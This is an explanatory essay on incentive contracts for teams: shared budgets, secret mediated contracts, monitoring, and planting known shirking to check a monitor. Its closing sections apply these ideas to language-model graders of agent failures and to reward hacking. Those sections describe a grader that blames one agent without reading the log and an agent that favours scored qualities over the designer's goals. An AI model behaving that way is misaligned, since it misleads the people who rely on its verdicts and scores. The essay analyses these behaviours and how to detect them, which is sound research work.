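They do not cover projects that can only succeed or fail. Suppose a project brings in $1,000 if it succeeds, and its chance of success is 90% if all six members of a team work, falling by 10 percentage points for each one who shirks. Each member's work costs that member $25 and adds $100 to expected revenue, so all six should work. Because working raises the chance of success by 10 points, it is worth $25 to a member only if they receive at least $250 more after success than after failure. That comes to $1,500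 for six members, but a balanced contract can pay out only $1,000 more after success, so it can motivate at most four of them. Failure doesn't show who shirked, because shirking by any member makes it more likely by the same amount.

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proved that a contract can always enforce efficient actions if the budget has to balance only on average. For example, the six could share revenue equally and contract with an outside insurer who pays each of them $8.50 after a success and collects $76.50 from each after a failure. The payments average to zero if everyone works, and together with the equal shares they make working just worthwhile. But the insurer gains $459 when the project fails and loses $51 when it succeeds, so Eswaran and Kotwal's objection applies again.

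Separate measurements of each member's work would make the problem much easier. In *Moral Hazard and Target Budgets*, Ishiguro and Yasuda (2018) studied an employer who fixes the total wage bill in advance and sees a possibly noisy measure of each employee's output. They proved that fixing the budget costs the employer nothing if at least two employees don't mind risk. For instance, two salespeople could each receive $100 plus the value of their own sales minus the value of the other's. Each would earn a full dollar for an extra dollar of sales. Because the wage bill would always be $200, the employer would have no reason to understate anybody's sales, and nobody would need to burn money.

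### Working in turn

When nobody measures individual work, members can sometimes supply the missing information themselves if they work one after another and the later ones see what the earlier ones did. Take a two-worker version of the firm, in which efficient effort is still 75 units each and efficient revenue is $225. One works in the morning. The other works in the evening, after seeing how much the first has done. The contract has three parts:

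- If revenue reaches $225, each receives $112.50.
- If revenue is $112.50 or less, the evening worker receives $56.25. The morning worker gets the rest, or makes up the difference if revenue is too low to pay it.
- If revenue is anywhere in between, the morning worker receives all of it.

If the morning worker has supplied 75 units, the evening worker nets $56.25 whether he finishes the job or goes home, so he may as well finish it. If the morning worker has supplied only 74, finishing would take more than 75 units of the evening worker's own effort, so he does better to go home with $56.25. Revenue is then $111, and the morning worker receives $54.75 for effort that cost him $54.76. He would have netted $56.25 by supplying 75 units.

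This contract balances the budget, reaches full efficiency and needs no large fines. It works because the evening worker sees the morning worker's effort and decides whether to stay or go home, which makes slacking in the morning visible in the revenue. But the two must be unable to renegotiate. After a morning of 74 units, finishing the job would still add far more revenue than is needed to compensate for the effort, so both would gain by abandoning the contract, and a morning worker who expected that might slack.

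### Secret instructions

When everyone works at once on a project that can only succeed or fail, no balanced contract based on the result alone can bring the team even close to efficiency, as Roy Radner and colleagues showed in 1986. *Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships* (Obara and Rahman, 2006) gets round this with a mediator, who can be a disinterested person or a machine. The mediator privately tells each member what to do and records the instructions, and the contract can depend on that record as well as on the result. The paper's example is a team with a "secret principal", and the six colleagues can form such a team.

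1. The mediator tells all six to work with a probability of 94%. In that case they share the revenue equally, and nobody pays anybody anything else.
2. With the remaining 6%, the mediator picks one member at random, secretly tells that member to shirk and tells the other five to work.
3. When the mediator has picked someone, the members make side payments once the result is known, on top of their equal shares of revenue. If the project succeeds, the chosen member pays each colleague $400. If it fails, each colleague pays the chosen member $1,600.

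With one member idle and five working, the project succeeds 80% of the time, so these side payments cancel out on average. They always add up to zero across the team, so no money leaves it.

When the mediator tells a member to work, his equal share of the revenue makes working worth $16.67 to him, less than the $25 it costs. But there is about a 1 in 20 chance that a colleague is secretly idle. In that case, the member's side payments are $2,000 higher if the team succeeds than if it fails, and his work raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. This adds about $10.10 on average, bringing the value of working to $26.77, so he works.

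The member chosen to be idle also obeys, because working would cost him $25 and make him more likely to have to pay his colleagues. Having a member idle occasionally costs the team an average of $4.50 out of a possible surplus of $750. Picking someone a tenth as often would cut this loss to 45 cents, but the side payments would have to be about ten times as large.

The scheme works because a failure cannot be evidence against the member who was told to shirk. He could disobey only by working, which would make failure less likely. He can therefore safely receive the others' fines, even though nobody knows whether any of the five shirked or which of them did.

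*Mediated Partnerships* (Rahman and Obara, 2010) states the general principle that a partnership can provide incentives only if there is some pattern of behaviour under which a profitable deviation would let the team statistically identify a member as innocent. An earlier version (Rahman and Obara, 2008) distinguishes identifying an innocent member from detecting a deviation. A contract can deter a deviation that changes the probabilities of what people observe. If the budget must also balance, somebody has to receive the fines, and it should be someone who could not have caused the change. Rahman and Obara proved that balanced secret contracts can bring every possible team with a given set of observations close to any behaviour it might want if and only if someone can be cleared after any disobedience.

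The same idea explains why several of the other contracts work. Ada is innocent whenever revenue falls below $562.50, the inspector is not responsible for lateness, and a budget breaker who supplies no effort cannot have shirked. Rasmusen's lotteries instead rely on the agents' aversion to risk, without identifying anyone as innocent.

Unlike Ada's colleagues, the members of a team with a secret principal routinely make large payments. A chosen member pays out a total of $2,000 after a success, and he must be bound to the contract before he learns that the mediator has picked him. The scheme also depends on secrecy. If chosen members always told their colleagues, colleagues who heard nothing would know that no side payments were at stake, and they would shirk.

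Secrecy may matter less in a lasting relationship. Vong (2025), in *Dynamic mediation and moral hazard*, studied a firm that passes messages between a single worker and its clients. The best plan starts with occasional random choices that the worker knows about but the clients don't, including some to cut corners. Later it switches to open communication, with ordinary rewards and penalties.

Obara and Rahman acknowledge that secret contracts are vulnerable to collusion. In the example of the six colleagues, a chosen member would gain about $983 on average if one colleague shirked. The colleague would lose about $192 by shirking, so a $200 bribe from the chosen member would leave both better off.

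## Can a monitor stop shirking, and who monitors the monitor?

All these contracts are designed for teams in which nobody can see who worked. A more obvious remedy is to pay someone to watch. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz built their theory of the firm on that idea ten years before Holmström published his theorem, but they recognized that the monitor can also shirk.

### Why Alchian and Demsetz thought firms exist

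Alchian and Demsetz start their argument from how a team produces. What one member's effort adds depends on what the others are doing, so the team's output can't be split into a separate product for each member. In the loaders' table, one man's hard work adds $30 to output when the other man eases off and $40 when the other works hard too, so no fixed part of the $100 is his.

People will form such a team only if it produces enough more than they could produce separately to cover the cost of organising it. The firm of six does not, because a worker would come out $56.25 ahead working alone, the same as in a perfectly run team. The example helps with the arithmetic, but its workers would have no reason to form the firm.

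Alchian and Demsetz use "metering" to mean both measuring what people do and matching their rewards to it. When nobody can tell from the output who did what, somebody has to watch the inputs, such as how hard a man lifts and how often he rests. The loaders could watch each other, but each would spend his own time and effort watching and get only a share of the benefit, so they would watch too little for the same reason that they work too little. Competition from outsiders wouldn't solve the problem either, because a newcomer who replaced a slack loader would have the same reason to slack.

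It may therefore be worthwhile to have one person specialise in watching. Suppose watching costs a foreman $10 in effort, and he pays each loader $42 for hard work and nothing for easing off. Each loader gains $17 by working hard, compared with $15 when both ease off, so they accept and work hard. The foreman collects $100, pays out $84 and keeps $16, or $6 after subtracting the cost of his effort. Hard work adds only $20 to the surplus, so if watching cost more than that, the team would do better without it.

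But a foreman on a fixed wage of $16 is paid the same whether he watches or dozes, and dozing saves him $10. Alchian and Demsetz would make him the residual claimant, who keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else. If he dozes and the loaders notice, they ease off and output falls to $30. He still owes them $84 unless he can show that they eased off.

He also needs the power to act on what he sees. Essential Scholars (2023) describes a professor who put students in charge of group research projects. The group leaders received no reward for coordinating the work and could not dismiss anyone, so they had little reason to pick a fight with classmates they would go on seeing. The arrangement reduced shirking without eliminating it. Alchian and Demsetz's monitor has five rights that together make him an owner:

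- to keep the residual;
- to observe what the inputs do;
- to be the one party common to all the contracts, so that he can revise one member's terms without consulting the rest;
- to change the membership of the team;
- to sell these rights.

They argue that this bundle defines the classical firm. They deny that an employer has any special authority. In their view, telling a typist which letter to type is like telling a grocer which tin to hand over, and the sanction in both cases is to take one's business elsewhere. They expect small profit-sharing partnerships instead in work like law, where an owner can watch a lawyer at a desk all day without learning whether the lawyer is thinking about the case.

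The theory remained vague about how members are paid. The monitor is supposed to pay each member the value of what that member adds and keep the rest, but there may be nothing left. In the firm of six, paying $1.50 for each unit of effort would use up all the revenue. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* describes a worse case, in which a product needs the effort of two people. Each of them adds the product's entire value, so there is not enough to pay them both.

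For Holmström, the owner's main job was to break the budget, which requires no watching, so the owner could be a distant shareholder who sees only the revenue. Alchian and Demsetz's owner has to be close enough to watch the team work. That owner also keeps what is left after paying wages and so gains when the team does well, whereas a budget breaker gains when the team fails.

### Does the monitor have to own the firm?

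Workers might hire their own monitor, rather than be hired by the monitor as in Alchian and Demsetz's account. Economists often illustrate this with a story that John McManus published in 1975. On a fast stretch of the Yangtze, a team of men hauls boats upstream while an overseer whips them. When an American passenger protests, the captain explains that the men own the right to pull boats there and have hired the overseer themselves.

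The story is close to worthless as evidence. *Did Chinese laborers on the Yangtze pay someone to whip them?* (2022) traces it to the economist Steven Cheung, who was a wartime refugee in Guangxi, travelling on a river other than the Yangtze, when his mother told him that the boatmen had hired the man with the whip. Cheung later recalled that he had tried to talk McManus out of publishing the story, and he acknowledged that his mother might have invented it to entertain her seven-year-old son. Later writers added to it. A 2015 article inserted a "titled English woman" into a passage it presented as a direct quotation from Cheung.

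The story may be false, but it can still show that such an arrangement is conceivable. If the pullers hire the overseer, they own the business and can dismiss him. They may have little trouble keeping him at work, because they would notice if he stopped using the whip, whereas a puller can lean on the rope without pulling it. The chain of monitors could then end with him. It would not end so soon if the monitor's own work were hard to observe, as it is for an airport inspector who may be studying the X-ray screen or daydreaming.

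Ownership can also make a monitor less reliable. When the loaders have finished, the foreman owes them $84, and only he can say whether they earned it. He can keep the money by falsely claiming that they eased off. A foreman known for doing this would struggle to find loaders next week, but loaders who fear being cheated may still not work hard today.

### Who pays for monitoring in the laboratory

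An experiment with students and tokens can easily test two parts of the theory, that team members fail to monitor one another and that they then turn to a specialist who takes a cut. Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach (2008), in *Monitoring in Teams*, formed groups of five team members and one specialist at the University of Erfurt. In each round, each member received 10 tokens to keep or contribute to a team project. The experimenters tripled the contributions and, by default, divided the proceeds equally among the members, so a member got back only 0.6 tokens for each token contributed.

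Monitoring changed how the proceeds were divided. Each member could buy one unit of monitoring for one token. Once the members had bought enough units (two in some groups, four in others), half of the proceeds went to members in proportion to their contributions, and each token contributed returned 1.8 tokens to its contributor. With all five units, all of the proceeds were divided this way, and each token returned 3. Alternatively, the specialist decided how much monitoring to buy and took a quarter of the proceeds.

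If everybody contributed fully, a member earned 29 or 30 tokens a round when the members monitored one another and 22.5 when a specialist monitored them. If nobody monitored or contributed, a member earned 10. A selfish member would want monitoring but prefer that the others pay for it, so the specialist seems like sensible insurance against nobody monitoring.

After trying each system, 24 groups of students voted three times on which to use, and they chose the specialist monitor in only one of the 72 votes. When students monitored one another, they bought enough monitoring to make contributing worthwhile in 93% of rounds. Many paid even when others had already paid enough. In the rounds before the votes, when the experimenters assigned each system in turn, specialists bought enough monitoring 82.5% of the time, compared with 95% for team members.

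Support for the specialist grew when mutual monitoring became harder. After the experimenters tripled the price of monitoring for team members but not for the specialist, groups chose the specialist in 61% of votes. In another version, each extra unit of effort was more burdensome than the last, and the only equilibrium among selfish members was for nobody to pay for monitoring. Of the eight groups, one chose the specialist in the first vote, four in the second and five in the third as mutual monitoring broke down, much as Alchian and Demsetz described. But Grosse and colleagues had difficulty finding parameter values that produced such an equilibrium, and small changes made it disappear. They concluded that the conditions under which mutual monitoring fails may be somewhat special.

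Their specialist took a fixed share, whereas Alchian and Demsetz's owner decides how much to pay the workers and so how much to keep. In *Limiting the Leader*, Boosey, Isaac and Ramalingam (2022) tested what happens when a monitor has that freedom. They put students in teams of four for 20 periods and made one member of each team its leader. Before anyone invested, the leader announced what sum they would take from the team's revenue and whether the team would divide the rest equally or in proportion to investment. Both announcements were binding.

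Just under half of the leaders raised investment towards the efficient level when proportional sharing was free, and fewer than a quarter did when it cost 20, a member's whole endowment for a period. Some leaders claimed more than the other members thought fair, and investment collapsed. Other leaders seldom paid for monitoring, especially where it was expensive. A third set of teams had no leader, and proportional sharing took effect automatically once revenue covered its cost of 20. Investment in these teams rose quickly towards the maximum. This version removed both the leader's choice and the leader's claim, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but it suggests that the leader was a bigger obstacle than the cost of monitoring.

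Boosey and colleagues review earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, leaders who divided the team's output refrained from taking too much, and free-riding fell sharply. In another, output also rose, but the leader received almost all of the gain.

Monitoring can only reduce shirking among workers who would otherwise shirk. In a field experiment summarised by the Innovation Growth Lab, Daniel Nagin and colleagues varied how often an employer checked its staff's work. A significant fraction of employees shirked more when checks became rarer, but many did not respond, and the difference was related to how well they thought the employer treated them.

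In both laboratory studies, a computer recorded everybody's contribution perfectly, so no monitor could shirk unnoticed or lie about what a worker had done. Team members knew whether monitoring was in force before they chose how much to contribute.

### Planting some shirking for the monitor to find

In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, whose title is a question from Alchian and Demsetz's article, Rahman (2012) asked how to pay a monitor when monitoring takes effort and no one can see whether he is doing it. In the opening example of the 2010 version, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check the till against the bills every night and report whether they match. If she pays him a bonus for either answer, he will give that answer without checking. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to check either.

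Ann's solution is to take money from the till now and then without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. He has to count the money to know which report will get him paid.

Rahman applies the same idea to a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Suppose working costs Friday $1 and watching costs Robinson $1. The owner secretly tells Friday to work nine times out of ten and to shirk the tenth time, and pays Robinson for a report that matches the instruction.

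| The owner told Friday to | Robinson reports "worked" | Robinson reports "shirked" |
|---|---|---|
| Work (9 times in 10) | $2 | $0 |
| Shirk (1 time in 10) | $0 | $18 |

If Robinson watches and tells the truth, he earns $3.60 on average, or $2.60 after the cost of watching. If he rests and always gives the same report, whether "worked" or "shirked", he averages $1.80, so he watches. The less common report has to pay more when correct, because if both correct reports paid $2, watching would leave him with $1, and he would do better to rest and report "worked" every time.

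Friday can't work every day, because Robinson would then know the right answer without looking. Robinson doesn't have to watch every day either. If he watches one day in five and Friday can't tell which, paying Friday a little over $5 for each day of work that Robinson confirms is enough to keep Friday working. The owner can come as close as she likes to having Friday always work and Robinson always rest if she has Robinson watch less often and tells Friday to shirk less often, but the payments grow without limit as she does so. She can avoid losing the day's work by instead asking Friday to do something that doesn't affect his work, such as wearing socks of a different colour, and paying Robinson to notice it.

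Obara and Rahman's contracts also use secret instructions to shirk, so that there is a member who can safely receive the others' fines. Here, the instructions let the owner check the monitor's report against an answer the owner already knows.

This scheme reverses Alchian and Demsetz's conclusion about ownership. If Robinson owned the firm, he would have to pay Friday himself after the work was done, so he would never confirm that Friday had earned the money. Rahman assumes that the two won't meet again, since otherwise Friday could retaliate. Robinson also must not be the one who gives Friday the instructions. The scheme's main weakness is collusion. If Friday tells Robinson what the owner said, neither needs to make any effort.

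Rahman argues that the owner doesn't need an endless chain of checkers to make sure Robinson watches thoroughly, because a monitor's shortcuts matter only if they make the reports worse. Suppose Robinson finds an easier way of watching that produces the same reports as thorough watching would, whatever Friday does. Those reports still reveal Friday's shirking, so the owner can let Robinson use the easier method. If a shortcut does change the reports, the planted cases can expose it. When there are only finitely many ways to watch, the search for easier ones must eventually end.

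Real organisations use versions of this contract. American airport security superimposes pictures of bombs on inspectors' screens. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, has mixed images of known quality into the ones workers are paid to check.

### A model that grades its teammates

A language model that grades its teammates' contributions is a monitor in Alchian and Demsetz's sense, because it examines what each of them did as well as the final result. It can read every message, but much like the lawyer's employer, it doesn't know what the activity was worth. For Chen and colleagues, a message's value depends on how the run would have gone otherwise, and the log of a single run doesn't show that.

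Failure attribution is the closest thing to such grading that researchers now test. A model reads the record of a failed run and names the agent and the step responsible. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose error ultimately caused the failure. The judge in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reasons about the log without correcting the suspect step and rerunning the task.

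In Rahman's theory, the grader's reward should depend on whether it matches answers it can't see. Some training already works this way. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a grader called AgenTracer, which its developers trained on 2,500 failed runs with labelled error steps. The labels are the hidden answers, like the money missing from Ann's till. The paper tests AgenTracer on another 184 failures.

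A grader can learn to neglect reading the log even if it doesn't dislike reading, because training reinforces whatever verdicts earn reward, and verdicts reached without reading may earn plenty. Suppose the planner is at fault in 80% of labelled failures and the checker in 20%. A grader that always blames the planner names the right agent 80% of the time without looking at the log. Robinson's pay suggests rewarding a correct verdict against the checker four times as highly, so that blaming the same agent every time earns only half as much as getting every case right. Asking the grader for the exact step at fault also helps, because it can name the right agent for the wrong reason.

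Ungrounded grades can also be nearly uniform. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of agents made joint decisions under risk and then rated their own share of the credit or blame. They chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of trials, and each agent used about two levels on average, while humans used four. An even split is sometimes correct, but ratings that hardly vary are of little use for deciding whom to reward.

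Good answer keys are hard to make. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a failed run may contain several steps that each meet the test for a decisive error. A grader then loses reward if it names a real cause other than the labelled one. Hindsight can also make an agent seem to have shirked when it acted sensibly on a teammate's false report. The method in *CoLFA* (2026) therefore has the judge assess each action against the agent's task and the information available at that step. Because the 184 test cases are all failures, they can't show whether a grader would blame an agent in a run where none made a mistake, or how well it would divide the credit for a success.

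The grader should have no stake in who gets the credit. If it kept any credit it withheld from its teammates, it would face the same temptation Robinson would if he owned the firm. Grading its own work raises a similar problem. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) has language models grade one another, checks their scores against questions with known answers, and examines how much self-evaluation and visible model names affect those scores.

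Someone also has to judge the grader's explanations, and researchers often use another model to do it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to score explanations against human judgments, and two other models doing the same task ranked the graders in much the same order. Three models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker support than the human judgments.

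Planted errors could supply new test cases after training, provided that nobody tells the grader about them. In Avalon, any agent can read a teammate's full record, so the developers would have to ensure that the record the grader reads omits the instruction to make a deliberate mistake.

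## How much should pay depend on a measure of individual work?

A monitor can rarely measure effort exactly, because a foreman's observations, sales counts and customer complaints all reflect luck as well as work. An employer must decide which of these measures to put in the contract and how much pay should depend on each. In the simplest models, the employer should use all the available evidence, but later work found good reasons to ignore much of it.

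### Which measures belong in the contract

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered an employer who sees the result of a worker's effort, x, and could also see a second signal, y. The worker dislikes risk. He proved that making pay depend on y as well as x can make both of them better off if and only if y carries information about effort that x does not already contain. y is useless when the probability of seeing x and y after effort a can be written as g(x, y) × h(x, a), because effort then affects only h, which does not involve y.

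Holmström uses burglary insurance as an example in his Nobel lecture. Good locks make a break-in less likely, but suppose they don't affect how much a burglar takes once inside. The insurer can then learn something about the locks from the fact that a break-in happened, but nothing more from the size of the loss. The policyholder should therefore pay a fixed sum towards any burglary, and the insurer should cover the rest, however large.

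A signal can also be useful because it shows how much of a result was due to luck. In the 1979 article, a repairer earns more the longer a machine keeps running, but the machine may fail because of a part he does not maintain. He should earn more for the same running time if that part caused the failure.

Even a very noisy signal can give a worker a reason to work, though it also makes his pay more random. Suppose a supervisor glances at a worker once a day. The worker looks busy 60% of the time if he is working and 50% of the time if he is slacking. The employer adds $1 to his pay when he looks busy and deducts $1.50 when he doesn't. These adjustments cancel out on average if he works, but he loses an average of 25 cents a day if he slacks.

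Variance measures how widely an amount spreads around its average, and here it is 1.5. Assume that a worker finds risky pay as bad as losing half its variance in dollars. The risk then costs him the equivalent of 75 cents, three times the incentive the scheme provides. But if the employer divides both adjustments by 100, the incentive falls to a quarter of a cent and the cost of the risk to less than a hundredth of a cent. Any informative signal is therefore worth using if the adjustments are small enough, because the cost of the risk falls with the square of their size, while the incentive falls only in proportion.

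Workers' dislike of risk is also why pay should not depend on an uninformative signal. If pay varies with a coin toss, the employer can replace the gamble with a slightly smaller guaranteed sum that the worker likes equally well.

Holmström pointed out that the result does not show how valuable a signal is. A signal may not be worth the money it costs to collect, and an employer who uses only simple contracts may be unable to benefit from it.

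### Subtracting the luck that colleagues share

Relative performance evaluation means judging a worker against others who face the same luck. Two salespeople, Ben and Carla, sell the same product in neighbouring districts. Each one's measured sales are the sum of three things:

- effort, which adds $1 of sales per unit;
- a shock common to both, such as the state of the economy, with a variance of 9;
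- private luck, with a variance of 1.

If Ben's bonus depends on his own sales alone, the measure has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. Subtracting all of Carla's sales removes the common shock but adds her private luck to his, which leaves a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Subtracting a fraction k of her sales gives a variance of 9(1 − k)² + 1 + k². This is smallest at k = 0.9, where it equals 0.09 + 1 + 0.81 = 1.9. Subtracting slightly less than all of her sales is better because it adds less of her private luck while leaving in only a little of the common shock.

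Pay can depend more on a measure of individual work when the measure is less noisy. Suppose e units of effort cost a salesperson e²/20 dollars, so that 10 units would be efficient. In the model from Holmström's lecture, the best bonus per dollar of the measure is 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the measure, and c″ is how fast the cost of an extra unit of effort rises. In this example, r is 1 and c″ is 1/10.

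| What the bonus depends on | Variance | Bonus per dollar | Effort | Surplus per worker, after the cost of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own sales | 10 | $0.50 | 5.0 | $2.50 |
| Own sales minus colleague's | 2 | $0.83 | 8.3 | $4.17 |
| Own sales minus 0.9 of colleague's | 1.9 | $0.84 | 8.4 | $4.20 |
| Effort itself | 0 | $1.00 | 10.0 | $5.00 |

If the employer could compare him with nine colleagues, it could subtract almost all of their average sales and reduce the variance to about 1.1. A related method in reinforcement learning subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each attempt.

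Comparing Ben with Carla helps only because they share some luck. Without a common shock, the best k is zero, because the comparison would only add Carla's luck to Ben's pay. Holmström therefore concluded in his 1982 article that "Competition per se is worthless."

*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) surveys the conditions under which the best contract rewards a worker for a colleague's success. A worker's pay should rise with both workers' results if luck that helps one tends to hurt the other, or if one worker's effort makes the other more likely to succeed, as when two shops sell products that customers use together. In these cases, a colleague's good result is evidence that the worker made an effort, whereas when luck affects both workers in the same way, it is evidence that he was lucky.

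In real contracts, pay often depends on shared luck. According to VoxEU, chief executives' bonuses often take no account of how other firms in the industry did. This may be a mistake, but Holmström gives a reason for oil executives' pay to depend at least partly on the oil price. They decide how much to invest, and they would decide badly if the oil price didn't affect their pay.

### What comparison does to cooperation

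Under the best contract in the table, Ben receives 84 cents for each extra dollar he sells and loses 76 cents for each extra dollar Carla sells. He therefore loses money if he passes her a customer he can't serve himself, and he gains by spoiling one of her sales if doing so takes him little effort.

Ben and Carla would also gain by colluding. If both stop working, their sales fall together, so each loses only about 71 cents of bonus and saves $3.53 of effort. Neither could gain from such a pact if their bonuses depended only on their own sales. Fleckinger and colleagues explain that workers' ability to see each other's effort and make binding deals is a reason for collective pay, because under collective pay they will use those deals to keep each other working.

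A laboratory experiment shows how a prize can raise effort and lower output. In *Do Competitive Incentives in Team Production Lead to More Effort*, Dutcher, Oexl and colleagues (2019) put 264 people in Innsbruck into teams of four. Members chose how much effort to put into their own work and how much to help or sabotage each teammate. They all earned a share of team output. In some rounds one member also won a prize, and those who produced more had a better chance of winning it.

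In the model behind the experiment, the prize does not change output because its effects on members' own effort and on how they treat teammates cancel exactly. In a team of four low-ability members, a large prize should raise each member's own effort from about 10 to 104, but it should also turn help of about 10 for each teammate into sabotage of about 21 of each.

Across all teams, average output was about 410 without a prize, 328 with a small prize and 362 with a large one. People gave less help than predicted when the prize was small. When it was large, they put in less effort than predicted but also sabotaged one another much less. Every session began with the rounds without a prize, so some of the drop in output may have come from cooperation fading over time.

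An employer can pay workers to help each other, but Hideshi Itoh's 1991 article on incentives to help found that an employer may want either a clear division of labour or substantial teamwork, and nothing in between. Ben's case suggests why. Suppose that helping Carla tires him exactly as much as doing his own work. His last unit of work costs him 84 cents, so his first unit of help will too. To get any help, the employer must stop deducting 76 cents from his bonus for each dollar Carla sells and start adding 84 cents. The common shock then affects his bonus through both his own sales and Carla's, and the variance of the measure rises from 1.9 to 38. A small amount of help is not worth exposing him to that much risk.

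### Effort moves to what the employer measures

So far, workers have chosen only how hard to work at one job. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that the case for strong bonuses weakens when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. Two models in Rasmusen's chapter illustrate this, and numbers make them easier to follow.

A programmer divides a 40-hour week between writing new features and checking colleagues' code, and his employer can count only the features. A full week of features is worth $1,000, and a full week of checking is worth $2,000. Each task becomes more tedious the longer he does it, so spending a fraction t of the week on it is as unpleasant to him as losing 1,000t² dollars.

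| | Features | Checking | Value produced | Effort cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient week | 10 hours | 30 hours | $1,750 | $625 | $1,125 |
| Fixed wage | 20 hours | 20 hours | $1,500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Bonus equal to the value of features | 30 hours | 10 hours | $1,250 | $625 | $625 |

On a fixed wage, the programmer splits his time evenly between features and checking, because variety is less tiring. The bonus, which pays him exactly what features are worth, makes everyone worse off because each extra hour on features means one less hour of checking. To get him to divide his week efficiently with a simple bonus, the employer would have to make the bonus negative, charging him for the features he writes.

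This argument assumes that he works 40 hours however he is paid. If he can also sit idle, a fixed wage gives him no reason to work, and the surplus is zero. The bonus now gets him to spend 20 hours on features and none on checking, for a surplus of $250. Whether strong incentives on the measurable task help or harm depends on whether they draw effort from idleness or from other useful work. Random spot checks on what he is doing could restore the efficient week, and would be worthwhile if they cost less than $875.

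Holmström concludes that an employer can encourage work that is hard to measure either by paying for whatever poor measure of it exists or by paying less for the work that competes with it. If two tasks compete hour for hour and one of them is both essential and impossible to measure, it is best to pay no bonus, provided people will do some work without one. The American bank Wells Fargo instead set its branch managers demanding sales goals, and some of them opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million in profit and led to $185 million in penalties.

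### When the employer does not know what workers could do

The programmer's employer at least knows what the other task is. Dai and Toikka (2017), in *Robust Incentives for Teams*, asked what an employer should do if workers, who know all their own options, may have some that the employer has never thought of. The employer judges a contract by its guarantee, which is the lowest average result it could produce whatever those unknown options are.

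A sales contest gives the employer a very poor guarantee. Suppose the employer pays $100 to whichever of two salespeople sells more, or $50 to each if they tie. Unknown to the employer, each can steal the other's customers without effort. A salesperson who steals from an honest colleague is sure to win the $100, but if both steal, neither sells anything and each gets $50. No other choice ever earns more than stealing, so both steal, and the employer pays $100 for no sales.

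Dai and Toikka proved that any contract can fail in the same way if it lets workers disagree about which outcomes are better. Workers can disagree even if everyone's pay rises together. Suppose a poor result pays two workers nothing, a fair result pays them $5 and $2, and a good result pays each of them $10. The first worker prefers a certain fair result to a 40% chance of a good one, because $5 is more than $4, but the second prefers the gamble, because $4 is more than $2. Some set of hidden options would let each worker pursue his own preference at the other's expense, until together they produce almost nothing of value.

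To rule out all such disagreements, the workers' pay must always rise and fall together in fixed proportions. If the budget must also balance, each worker must get a fixed percentage of the total value. Pay then does not depend on individual sales figures, even if they are free and accurate. An owner who keeps part of the proceeds should also pay fixed percentages, because otherwise the workers might gain at the owner's expense.

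The example of the two loaders shows what such a contract guarantees. Suppose hard work costs each of them only $10, so that with equal shares both work hard and the surplus is $80. The first loader then finds a way to load that takes no effort but lowers output by $20. He saves $10 of effort and loses $10 of pay, so he is willing to use it. If the second loader does the same, output falls to $60 and neither makes any effort.

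Dai and Toikka proved that the outcome can be no worse than this. The guarantee is the output minus each member's effort cost divided by that member's share, calculated for whichever known set of actions gives the highest figure. Here it is 100 − 10/0.5 − 10/0.5 = $60. When hard work costs $25, the same calculation gives zero for hard work, so equal shares guarantee only the $30 the loaders would produce by easing off. Fixed shares limit the damage from free-riding but do not eliminate it.

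The argument needs strong assumptions. It assumes that nobody minds risk, so there is nothing to gain from removing shared luck, which was the reason for comparing Ben with Carla. It also assumes that workers can't receive less than zero, that the employer treats every conceivable option as possible and cares only about the worst case, and that if several patterns of behaviour are stable, the workers settle on the one the employer likes best. Most importantly, the employer must be able to measure the total value correctly. The contract doesn't ask the workers what their options are, although Dai and Toikka acknowledge that under their assumptions workers could be willing to report them truthfully. An employer who knew those options could usually do better with a different contract.

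### Reward hacking as a problem of several tasks

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises an AI system's score without achieving what its designers wanted. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat it as a case of Holmström and Milgrom's problem. In their model, an answer has several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the qualities as if guided partly by the score and partly by the designer's real goal.

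They prove that the agent puts less than the efficient amount of effort into the qualities that the evaluation leaves out. Suppose a designer cares equally about two qualities, but the evaluation covers only one, which it weights correctly. Each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If the score and the real goal influence the agent equally, the measured quality has a weight of 1 in its choices and the unmeasured quality has a weight of one half. The agent then spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality and 20% on the other, when an even split would be best.

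Wang and Huang describe their assumptions as ones that no alignment researcher should deny, but much of their result depends on one of them, that the score pulls the agent away from the designer's goal to some degree. The agent also never idles, because effort has no downside for it until the budget runs out. It therefore resembles the programmer who always works 40 hours, and the model cannot show what is lost by weakening the score.

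They also claim that the agent puts too much effort into a measured quality exactly when the evaluation gives it more weight than the designer does. This is wrong as stated. Suppose the designer gives accuracy, pleasantness and candour a weight of 1 each, while the evaluation gives accuracy 1.1 and pleasantness 5, and does not cover candour. With the same half-and-half influence, accuracy gets only about 11% of the effort, well below the efficient third, because pleasantness takes 87%. Predicting what an agent will neglect therefore requires comparing all the weights together.

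Wang and Huang also argue that reward hacking gets worse without limit as agents gain tools. Every pair of tools can interact, so the number of qualities that matter grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A team that tests five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100.

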